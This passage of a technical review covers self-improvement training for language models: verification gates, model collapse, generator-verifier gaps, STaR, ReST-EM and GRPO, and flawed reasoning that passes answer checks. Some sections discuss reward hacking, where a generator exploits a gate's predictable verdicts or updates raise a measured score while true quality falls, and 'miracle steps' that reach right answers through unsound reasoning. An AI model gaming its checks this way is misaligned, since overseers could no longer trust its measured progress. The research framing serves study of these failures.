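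The theory assumes that skill carries over between levels, in the sense that the ratio of accuracies on neighbouring levels stays within fixed limits for every model that training might reach. Whether it does depends on the task. Liu and colleagues tried the curriculum on ten kinds of exercise, after excluding those where the schedule made little difference. A strict progression from easy to hard scored 10.6 points higher than the mixture on one kind of arithmetic exercise, but 6.6 points lower on finding the nearest whole-number root. On nine of the ten, the best schedule kept some mixture of levels in every round.

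### Gates that judge new versions of a system

In the loops described so far, the verifier judges answers. A system that rewrites its own code or instructions also needs something to judge each new version of itself. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, call this a gate, a program that examines the current system and a proposed replacement and must always finish by accepting or rejecting the replacement. They prove that no gate that has to work for all possible programs can accept every true improvement and reject everything else.

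The proof uses a very simple idea of quality, in which a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now build a program q that runs the gate on the pair (p, q) and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so the gate has accepted a non-improvement.
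- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is better than p, so the gate has rejected a true improvement.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to Rice's theorem, the classical result that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. They extend it to a gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and to gates that use randomness and may be wrong up to a third of the time.

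Either guarantee is easy to achieve alone. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update. A more useful gate accepts an update only if there is a proof that it is an improvement, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself. Such a gate accepts only improvements, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many of them.

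Both guarantees can hold together again once the evaluation has limits. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, each produced within a time limit. The gate can then run them all. The self-referential trick fails because q would have to run the gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so q scores 0.

But this gate is reliable only for the limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise that score but lower the true one. With six tasks, for example, the series goes as follows.

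| Updates accepted | Correct within the time limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every update speeds up one task and breaks another, and the gate cannot detect the damage because the broken task already took too long to be counted. No program in this series refers to itself or is designed to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest re-evaluating occasionally with a longer time limit, which would reveal the damage.

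These are worst cases, and the impossibility theorem has little direct relevance to ordinary training. It concerns a gate that must be right about every program, whereas a training round only needs verdicts that correlate with quality. The verifier that accepts 80% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones fails both of the theorem's requirements, yet it raised accuracy from 40% to 93%. The theorem rules out a fully automatic gate with a universal guarantee but, as Moser and colleagues say, it does not rule out self-improvement. They also see the self-referential program as a formal counterpart of reward hacking, since a generator that can predict the gate's decisions can exploit them. The theorem gives no estimate of how often a trained model would do so.

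The series of harmful updates is closer to practice because it needs only a test that leaves out part of what matters, and real tests have time limits, fixed sets of questions and similar restrictions. The construction shows that a model's score can rise while the model steadily gets worse, but not that training is likely to lead to this.

### Loops that take in nothing from outside

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, asks what happens when nothing outside the loop corrects it. Suppose that a new model R trains to imitate unselected samples from the current model Q. Its average loss is

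H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q), the entropy of Q, does not depend on R, and D measures how far R differs from Q. The loss is lowest when R equals Q, so a perfect student reproduces its teacher and nothing improves.

When each model is trained on a finite number of samples from the last one, the copies get worse. Zenil measures diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ. If each new model exactly reproduces the frequencies among its N training samples, diversity falls on average by a fraction 1/N per round. With 100 samples per round, about half the diversity is lost after 69 rounds. This is a simple version of model collapse, the degradation that can follow repeated training on synthetic data.

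An early version of the paper claimed that such decline is inevitable as the share of outside data approaches zero. The revised version withdraws this claim. If a fraction α_t of each round's training distribution comes from a fixed outside source, the remaining distance from that source is the starting distance multiplied by (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) and so on. With outside shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the distance shrinks to zero even though the shares also approach zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it never falls below half its starting value. The outcome in this model depends on the cumulative amount of correction. Zenil adds that a proof checker or the rules of a game can provide correction even if the model generates all the training examples.

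In Zenil's experiment, a program tried to identify the hidden rules behind 48 sequences of zeros and ones. It saw the first eight digits of each sequence and then received one more digit in each of 14 rounds. In the closed loop, where each extra digit was the program's own prediction, it found one rule, and its final accuracy on later digits was 54%, close to chance. When the extra digits were true digits from random positions, it found 42 rules and its accuracy reached 99%. When it could choose the positions where its leading hypotheses disagreed most, it found all 48. In all three conditions, the program's chosen rule fitted every digit it had accepted, so checking that fit could not show whether the program was learning.

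The closed loop's design nearly guaranteed its outcome, since a hypothesis's own predictions can hardly refute it. The experiment used no language model, and the closed loop had no verifier that could rank one candidate above another. The successful loops received new facts as well as verdicts on the program's output. The experiment shows that a system's agreement with itself is poor evidence of progress, but it does not test a model that can judge its own answers better than chance.

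A second model used as a judge may share the first model's blind spots. Zenil compared how 26 versions of released models predicted simple digit sequences, focusing on behaviour that no weighting of a large set of simple rules could explain. This unexplained behaviour was more similar within a model family (correlation 0.47) than across families (0.29). Zenil calls this result exploratory because the test was chosen after an earlier comparison had found no family effect.

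When a model uses its own judgement to select the training examples, the loop does more than imitate, and Zenil's calculation does not show whether the model improves. Repeated sharpening can make the model better or worse. In the earlier example with the empty response, squaring the probabilities once helps, but squaring them again does more harm than the first round did good.

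## Laboratory measurements of the gap between generating and verifying

The theory takes the verifier's error rates as given, but the gap they produce in a real model has to be measured. In 2024, Song and colleagues measured it for 21 models from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and 01.AI's Yi series, with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. All were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Instruction training can already include some self-improvement, as it did for Llama 3.1, and this would have made the results harder to interpret.

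For each question, a model wrote 128 solutions and then gave one verdict on each. The main experiments used three ways of getting a verdict:

- Multiple choice. The score is the probability that the model gives to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". Selection keeps roughly the top fifth of the solutions to each question.
- Reasoned score. The model writes a justification of up to 50 words and then a mark from 1 to 10. Selection keeps marks of 8 or more. In a variant, the model concludes only "correct" or "incorrect".
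- Tournament. The model compares solutions in pairs and the winners advance, for five rounds.

Measuring the gap in this way requires no training.

### School mathematics

The table shows results for the Qwen-1.5 series on the GSM8K test problems. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B), and gaps are in percentage points. The relative gap is the gap as a share of the distance from a perfect score.

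| Model size | Accuracy before selection | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, reasoned score | Gap, tournament | Relative gap, reasoned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.1% |
| 1.8B | 32.8% | 2.7 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 3.1% |
| 4B | 50.2% | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7B | 53.2% | 7.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.5% |
| 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 8.0% |
| 32B | 70.3% | −2.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 | 8.4% |
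| 72B | 74.6% | 4.8 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 15.0% |

Most of these gaps are small, and the method of verification matters as much as the size of the model. Multiple choice gave the largest gain for the 7B model but made the 14B model's selected solutions worse than its average ones. The reasoned score gave smaller gains but was more dependable, producing a positive gap for every medium-sized and large model in the study.

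Song and colleagues conclude that the smallest models cannot improve themselves, naming Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. Their figures support this for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. For Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, the gaps were well under one point with the reasoned score, but 3.4 and 2.2 points with multiple choice. These two models may hold some information about correctness that they cannot use in a written assessment.

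Their best-known finding is that the relative gap grows with the computation used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. With the reasoned score, it rose from 1.6% to 14.3% across the four Qwen-2 models and from 0.4% to 12.2% across the three Llama-2 models. They conjecture that it increases linearly with the logarithm of pretraining computation, with a different slope for each series. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

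Some of the rise is due to the generator's higher accuracy, since a weak verifier's relative gap is roughly proportional to that accuracy if its acceptance rates stay fixed. The increase in accuracy from 50% for Qwen-1.5 4B to 75% for the 72B model would then raise the relative gap by about half. The gap more than doubled, so the larger model does seem to have been the better verifier. But each line is based on only a handful of models, and the table shows a dip at 7B. The pattern was also absent in the instruction-trained versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5, though it appeared in those of Llama-2.

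The verification methods often disagreed about the same solution, which suggests that combining them could help. For Qwen-2 72B, multiple choice, the yes-or-no verdict and the reasoned score gave gaps of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.1 points alone, and 3.7 points when a solution had to pass all three. For Qwen-1.5 14B, requiring all three still lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. The most common score was 10 out of 10 for every model whose scores were plotted.

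### Swapping the generator or the verifier

When one model plays both roles, a larger model changes both at once. Song and colleagues separated the two by letting models judge each other's solutions. These are the gaps for Qwen-2 on GSM8K with multiple-choice verification:

| Generator (accuracy before selection) | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
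| 0.5B (26.2%) | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| 1.5B (48.8%) | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 |
| 7B (76.4%) | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| 72B (81.7%) | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

With few exceptions, the gap grows with a larger verifier and shrinks with a larger generator, whose remaining errors are harder to detect. The 72B model's verdicts nearly doubled the accuracy of the smallest model's solutions but raised the accuracy of its own by only 2.4 points. The smallest model's verdicts lowered the accuracy of the 72B model's solutions.

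The figures on the table's diagonal, where a model judges itself, are all between 2 and 6 points. The large numbers on the right do not measure self-improvement, because a larger model gives the verdicts.

### Trivia and sudoku

On 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the gap was close to zero. The four Qwen-2 models answered between 7% and 41% correctly, and selecting answers by multiple choice changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. No model in the study gained a full point, and a few lost one or two. Song and colleagues suggest that a fact either appeared in a model's training data or did not, so checking an answer requires the same knowledge as giving it.

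Another possible reason is that selecting among a model's answers helps only when the model gets the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others. If a model always named the right person for the facts it knew and never did for the rest, even a perfect verifier could not improve its accuracy.

Sudoku should be the opposite case, since checking a grid is much easier than filling one. The test used 288 four-by-four puzzles, and the models were prompted to reason step by step both when solving and when checking. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and selection raised this to 25.8%. Llama-3.1 70B rose from 1.7% to 7.2%, and Qwen-1.5 72B from 2.0% to 3.3%. No smaller model gained as much as one percentage point. Being large was not enough, though, since selection cut Llama-3 70B's accuracy from 1.6% to 0.8%, and filtering by Llama-2 70B's verdicts removed essentially all of its few correct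 solutions.

Low starting accuracy limits what an imperfect verifier can add, but it does not explain these results. Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1% of the puzzles. A verifier that accepted 80% of correct grids and 30% of wrong ones would have added about three points, but the measured gap was −0.1. The model's verdicts were therefore almost unrelated to correctness, although a few lines of code could have checked every grid perfectly. Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining data contains much graded mathematics but little sudoku checking. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they had no way to predict which tasks a model could improve on.

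All these figures come from models released in 2023 and 2024, with answers limited to 512 tokens. Current models reason at much greater length, so the model sizes at which a gap appeared are unlikely to be the same for them. The finding that the gap depends on the task and the method of checking is more likely to hold.

### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, later reached a different result for factual knowledge. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, so that they would know what the models had read about them. They wrote ten paraphrases of each fact and used these to fine-tune eight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 series, ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters. After each pass through the data, they tested generation by asking the model to name the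 cure, and verification by asking whether a proposed cure was correct. Guessing on the verification test would score 50%. The training data contained statements of the facts but no questions of either kind.

Verification developed first in all eight models. For a period, each model could verify facts well above chance, but its answers to direct questions were nearly always wrong. With more training, generation usually caught up, though it never did in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, which developers normally monitor, fell smoothly throughout and did not show the gap opening or closing.

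Davidson and colleagues then continued training the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. The models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts. Verification, which the models had learned first, declined more slowly and settled at a higher level, especially in the larger models.

In a third experiment, they replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models switched to the new answer when asked directly, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. The training data contained no statement that the old answer was now false. This resembles the blind spot in the theory of repeated rounds, because a verifier that accepts both answers cannot remove the outdated one. It is less clear how much this would matter in self-training, because the updated models had almost stopped producing the old answer.

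To see whether released models behave similarly, they asked versions of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 about share-index closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which differ in how much people write about them. The models could neither recall nor verify results for obscure or old events. For better-covered events they could verify results but not reliably recall them, and for the best-covered events they could do both. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. More reasoning effort did not close the gap.

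Davidson and colleagues think that Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia because the models had seen those facts often enough for generation and verification to converge. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the models answering only 7% to 41% of the questions correctly. A mixture of facts that a model knew well and facts it did not know at all would fit the results better.

More importantly, the two studies measured different gaps. Song and colleagues tested whether a model could pick the better of its own answers, while Davidson and colleagues mostly tested whether it could recognise a true answer that somebody else proposed. Recognising other people's correct answers does not necessarily let a model improve by selecting among its own. A model that recognises the right cure but never names it has no correct sample to select. It may also find its own wrong answers harder to reject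 than someone else's, because it already found them plausible.

The published averages for basketball scores are consistent with GPT 5.4 gaining a lot, or nothing, by filtering its own answers. If it had an even chance of recalling each score and judged its own answers as reliably as other people's, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. If it always recalled half of the scores and never the other half, filtering would add nothing. Davidson and colleagues define a gap for a model's own answers, but they did not test selection or training on them. Their results make it unlikely that recognising and recalling a fact are always the same skill, but they do not overturn the finding that models gained nothing by filtering their own trivia answers.

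### Removing the gap on purpose

The studies so far observe where a gap exists. Swamy and colleagues came closer to a causal test by trying to remove a gap and checking whether an advantage of reinforcement learning disappeared with it.

They began with a comparison on summarising text, using small models from the open Pythia series and a set of human preferences between pairs of summaries. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the generator on those pairs directly, making the preferred summary more probable relative to the other. The alternative first trains a reward model on the same pairs. The generator then writes 25 new summaries of each text, the reward model ranks them, and the best and worst form a new pair. Training on the new pairs used the same DPO procedure and settings, so the methods differed only in the data for this last step. (It is thus a simple relative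 of the reinforcement learning that developers use.)

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the results against summaries written by people. Swamy and colleagues report these win rates, averaged over three runs:

| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| New pairs from the reward model, from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
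| DPO, then new pairs from the reward model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Training a reward model first helped, even though the reward model saw no human judgements that the generator had not seen. One proposed explanation is that judging is simpler to learn than writing. If so, the reward model is accurate because neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data. The second step then considers only generators that do well according to this simple judge, which is a much smaller set than all possible generators.

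They tested several rival explanations. Nearly tripling the training set with new texts barely helped, which suggests that the benefit did not come just from having more samples. The reward models' advantage remained when all the training summaries came from one model, which suggests that they were not better only at using varied data. Others had proposed that reward models cope better with unfamiliar summaries. The reward models did so here, but they were also better on familiar summaries, so this proposal did not fully explain their advantage.

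Two further results suggest that judging was the simpler task. The same network predicted human preferences less well than an ordinary reward model when it had to score a summary by adding up the probabilities of the summary's words, as a generator does. A reward model much smaller than the generator picked the best of 25 summaries about as well as one the same size as the generator, and a larger one did no better.

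For the main test, they changed the task in two ways that should leave little difference between judging and writing. First, they asked for two-word summaries, which leave a generator hardly any planning to learn. Adding the reward-model step raised DPO's win rate by 1.3 points, from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with a gain of 9.6 points for full summaries from a model of the same size.

Second, they kept full summaries but changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match, in order, a particular human-written summary that the model cannot see. A judge would need to know that hidden text, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. DPO scored 0.354, and the reward-model step did not improve on this, scoring 0.352. A second pass of ordinary DPO reached 0.358, so there was room for improvement.

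Both results matched the prediction of the hypothesis, which could easily have failed. But each change affected more than the gap. The test with two-word summaries also replaced human preferences with GPT-4o's, and such short summaries leave less for any method to improve. With ROUGE-L, the reward model had to predict how well a summary matched a text it was not given, so it may have failed because it was inaccurate rather than because judging had become as complex as writing. A stronger test would shorten the summaries gradually and check whether the advantage shrank with their length.

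Swamy and colleagues also predict that the advantage should disappear with unlimited preference data, since the generator could then learn everything directly. When they trained on smaller and smaller fractions of their data, the advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points, which neither confirms nor refutes the prediction. They expect a larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, but did not test this.

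They use the term "gap" in yet another sense, to mean a difference in how hard two functions are to learn from the same data. Their judge also learned from human labels. Their results therefore support training a separate judge more directly than they support having a model judge itself. They did find slight evidence for self-judging, since a generator trained with DPO could improve its win rate by ranking its own summaries with the score implied by its word probabilities, but the separate reward model ranked them considerably better.

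### Repeated rounds in the laboratory

Song and colleagues also trained models over several rounds on solutions the models had generated and selected themselves. They used the 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B versions of Qwen-1.5 on GSM8K, and each model judged a solution by writing a justification and then a yes-or-no verdict. Accuracy rose at first, but the gap fell close to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in the large models as in the small ones. On MATH, this took about four rounds.

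With multiple-choice verdicts, the 7B model's gap fell almost to zero after a single round. Written verdicts raised accuracy slightly on most questions, but multiple choice pushed it close to 0% or 100%, which probably closed the gap by leaving little variation for another round to use.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, rose from round to round when k was small and fell when k was large. The trained model was more likely to be right in a few attempts but had lost some correct answers that it used to find occasionally. Whether such a fall means a loss of ability is disputed. Song and colleagues suspected that the verifier was rejecting rare correct answers and letting the model settle on wrong ones. To test this, they repeated the rounds using the true answers to verify the samples, and pass@k no longer fell. It fell again when the 72B model judged the 7B model's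 solutions. The loss therefore came from errors in the verdicts and not simply from repeated training on selected samples.

These runs fit the strong form of the thesis, in which improvement stops once the model can no longer separate its better outputs from its worse ones. But they are a narrow basis for predicting a long training run, because the models worked through only a few rounds of one kind of problem, with one fixed way of asking for a verdict. A model with a gap near zero under that method may still have useful judgement, since different methods disagreed often enough that combining them worked better. Longer training might also improve the verifier, or bring in problems on which it is still informative.

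The experiments of Swamy and colleagues provide even less evidence about long runs, because they used only one round of new pairs. Davidson and colleagues followed models through successive stages of training, and the gap sometimes widened again. But it widened because the models lost the ability to produce facts that they could still recognise, so closing it would at best have restored that ability.

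## Training experiments that check answers against known solutions

Song and colleagues found that pass@k stopped falling from round to round when the researchers used known solutions to check answers, instead of having the models judge their own. Many of the best-known training experiments on reasoning used known solutions from the start.

### STaR

Models tend to solve more problems when they write out their reasoning before answering. In 2022 few datasets contained written reasoning to learn from, though many contained questions with bare answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used such questions to have a model write its own training examples. The name is short for Self-Taught Reasoner, and each round goes as follows:

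1. Attempt. The model sees about ten worked examples and then a question. It writes a chain of reasoning and an answer, once per question.
2. Filter. If the answer matches the key, the chain joins the training set.
3. Retry with a hint. For each question the model got wrong, the prompt now includes the correct answer, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it. If the new chain ends in that answer, it also joins the training set, but without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.
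4. Train. Developers fine-tune the original model, rather than its latest version, on everything kept. Starting afresh each time limits overfitting.
5. Repeat. The new model attempts the questions again, until accuracy stops rising.

Without the hints, the model learns nothing from the questions it fails, so progress ends when a new version solves no new questions.

Zelikman and colleagues tested GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

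| Task | GPT-J shown worked examples | GPT-J fine-tuned on bare answers | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 36.6% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, this nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. The hints made little difference on GSM8K because they contributed reasoning for only 0.5% of the training questions.

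The third task was adding two numbers of up to five digits. Accuracy reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written working. Hints sped up learning considerably. Accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in a single round with hints, and the model learned several lengths at once, whereas without hints it generally had to master one length before making progress on the next. The method also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin improving even on arithmetic.

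### ReST-EM

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar loop to Google's larger PaLM 2 models and to harder tasks: the competition problems in MATH and the introductory programming problems in APPS, where test cases replace the answer key. Its method, ReST-EM, draws many solutions to each problem instead of using hints, 32 in mathematics and 64 in programming. It keeps at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems do not dominate. Like STaR, it restarts from the original model in every round.

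The "EM" stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between two steps. Let P(θ) be the chance that a model π with parameters θ answers a given question correctly, and let q be any distribution that contains only correct outputs. With right-or-wrong rewards, the inequality behind the method reduces to

log P(θ) ≥ −D(q‖π),

where D measures how far the model is from q. The expectation step chooses the q that makes the two sides equal, which is the current model's own distribution with the wrong outputs removed. In practice, this means sampling and filtering. The maximisation step then changes θ to bring the model closer to q, which means fine-tuning on the kept samples. This raises the right-hand side, so P(θ) must rise too. With unlimited samples and perfect optimisation, average log P(θ) over the training questions can therefore never fall. The guarantee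 does not cover new questions.

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with every round, but most of the gain on the MATH test problems came in the first. The largest PaLM 2 model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, test accuracy fell in the second round. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only 2,342 training problems and MATH has 7,500. If they are right, the gains stopped because there were too few problems, even though the verifier still had the true answers. Repeating the loop did help on MATH. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached only 40.3%, so solutions from an improved model helped slightly more than extra solutions from the original one.

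Singh and colleagues also compared the model's solutions with ones written by people. The full method could supply several solutions per problem, so to make the comparison fair, they trained on exactly one solution to each of about 5,000 MATH questions. The model's solutions still produced the better model, possibly because they are closer to what the model would write anyway and so easier to learn from. But these were the questions that the model had solved at least once. Human solutions may help much more on the remaining third, for which the model had produced no correct solution.

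### Why this is reinforcement learning

Training on kept samples looks like ordinary imitation, but it is closely related to reinforcement learning. Let r(y) be 1 if output y is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The chance of success on one question is

P(θ) = Σ π(y) · r(y),

summed over all possible outputs. To raise P(θ), training should follow its gradient, the direction in which it increases fastest. Since the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y),

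∇P(θ) = Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y) = E[ r(y) · ∇log π(y) ].

A program can estimate the average on the right by sampling outputs from the model. For each sample, ∇log π(y) is the direction in which fine-tuning on y would move the model, and r(y) removes the wrong samples. One small step of fine-tuning on the correct samples is therefore a step of policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0 or 1. Zelikman and colleagues pointed this out for STaR, but noted that it uses the model's most likely words instead of sampling freely and takes many training steps on the same batch.

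After the first of those steps, the samples come from an outdated version of the model. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that fine-tuning on them still maximises a lower bound on the chance of success. The bound comes from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is the new probability of an output divided by its old one. The two sides are equal only at u = 1, so the bound loosens as the model moves away from the version that produced the samples.

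RLVR draws new samples throughout training. Its most common algorithm is GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO draws a group of answers to each question, then computes each answer's weight by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Wrong answers get negative weights, so training makes them less likely. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

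Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that these methods all raise the chance of success and differ in how they balance one question against another. Plain policy gradient maximises the average of P over questions. Rejection sampling with equal weight for each question maximises the average of log P, and an idealised GRPO maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√P). The derivatives of these functions give the value that each method places on a small increase in P:

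| Current chance of success | Plain policy gradient | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

The large values in the top row overstate what happens in practice, because when each attempt at a question has a 1% chance of success, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the more elaborate functions to the plain average.

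### What replaced STaR and ReST-EM

By 2025, GRPO and related methods had largely replaced repeated rounds of filtering. Reinforcement learning had also shifted from reward models trained on human preferences to automatic checks, a change that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) traces through DeepSeek-R1 and Tulu 3, an openly published training recipe. Filtering is still used to prepare models for reinforcement learning. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), for example, models first trained on their own filtered answers, because some models that went straight to reinforcement learning mixed languages or produced irrelevant text.

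The newer method's advantage depends on how well developers carry out the older one. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct samples only, but kept drawing new samples from the current model. Its average score on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 56.1%, compared with 56.3% for GRPO. The model trained only on correct samples improved faster at first, but then its outputs became less varied, its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it.

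Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a larger difference on a synthetic counting task with at most 100 training questions. GRPO raised accuracy from 67.3% to 77.8% on one set of questions, while fine-tuning on correct samples left it at 66.9%, even after a search for the best settings. The fine-tuning samples all came from the untrained model, and drawing new ones in each of three rounds raised accuracy to 70.1%. Most of the correct samples also came from easy questions, a problem that ReST-EM reduces by keeping at most ten per question. Together with the results of Xiong and colleagues, this suggests that fresh samples account for a good part of GRPO's advantage, but Chaudhry's runs changed too many things at once to show how much.

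### Whose verdict it is

In STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues describe as a way for a model to improve itself, the model writes all the reasoning and a filter keeps only the reasoning that reaches the known answer. The filter would work just as well if the model could not judge its own reasoning at all. The gains from STaR, ReST-EM and RLVR are therefore evidence about the value of an outside signal rather than of self-judgement. Singh and colleagues describe ReST-EM as learning from external feedback.

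Chaudhry's control runs show how much the result of training can depend on the reward signal. The untrained model had an accuracy of 67.3%. With the same questions and GRPO settings, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy to 78.7%, while rewarding any answer in the requested format lowered it to 63.7% and rewarding answers at random lowered it to 47.7%. Each control was a single run, but the differences are large. The format reward did raise the accuracy of ordinary random samples from 42.5% to 60.3%, so that measure can improve even when the reward contains no information about correctness.

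The answer key does not fully explain STaR's gains. When Zelikman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on the answers alone, it reached 60.0% on CommonsenseQA. STaR without hints used the same key to select among solutions that the model proposed, and it reached 68.8% while training on fewer of the questions. The difference must come from the reasoning that the model wrote, both in training and at test time.

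### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checking a solution against an answer key tests only the final answer, so faulty reasoning can pass. For example, someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found many such false positives in the solutions of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rewarded only for correct final answers. They sorted them into six types, including rules inferred from a few cases and errors that happened not to affect the result. In the type they call miracle steps, the solution suddenly states the right answer after reasoning that doesn't lead to it.

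Many miracle steps may come from memory. Mang and colleagues had the model answer directly, without reasoning. The correct answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other false positives. A flawed solution that ends in a correctly remembered answer will pass an answer check every time, like the hidden errors in the theory of repeated rounds.

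Many correct answers can come from unsound reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model had a 57.9% chance of reaching the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. This fell to 26.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to judge the reasoning sound. Stronger models made the same kind of mistake. On a set of 32 questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 came from unsound reasoning. These questions were chosen because the smaller model had solved them only by unsound reasoning, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary questions.

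Several features of a training loop affect how many false positives it keeps. Multiple-choice questions are especially vulnerable because random guesses are sometimes right. If GPT-J, which began at 36.6% on the five-way CommonsenseQA questions, either reasoned soundly to the right answer or guessed at random, about 43% of the chains kept in the first round would have been lucky guesses. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at higher temperatures also let in more bad reasoning and led to worse models. Singh and colleagues left out STaR's hints because the hints substantially increased the number of false positives in early trials.

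*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that checking only final answers during training can still improve reasoning. Sound reasoning usually leads to a correct answer more often than unsound reasoning. If half of a model's solutions are sound, and 90% of the sound ones but only 20% of the others reach the correct answer, then keeping only the solutions with correct answers raises the sound share from 50% to 82%. This works only where the model produces some sound solutions. If it solves a problem only by luck or memory, every solution that passes the check is a bad example to train on.

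### Checking the steps as well

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tried a stricter filter called Verified Self-Improvement (VSI). It keeps a solution only if it passes four checks:

- The final answer matches the key.
- At least 80% of the calculations that a program can find in the text are correct. If it finds none, the solution passes.
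- No named quantity changes by more than half between mentions over two steps apart, which may mean that the model made up a number.
- The numbers make sense, so that a count of people, for example, is a whole number and not negative.

Zhang trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking for five rounds on GSM8K, with eight solutions to each of 7,473 problems. Each round continued from the latest model, unlike in STaR. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

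| Solutions kept | Share kept in round 1 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 12.5% | 80.5% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Those with the correct answer | 78% | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Those with the most common answer | 80% | 80.5% | 84.0% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 85.1% |
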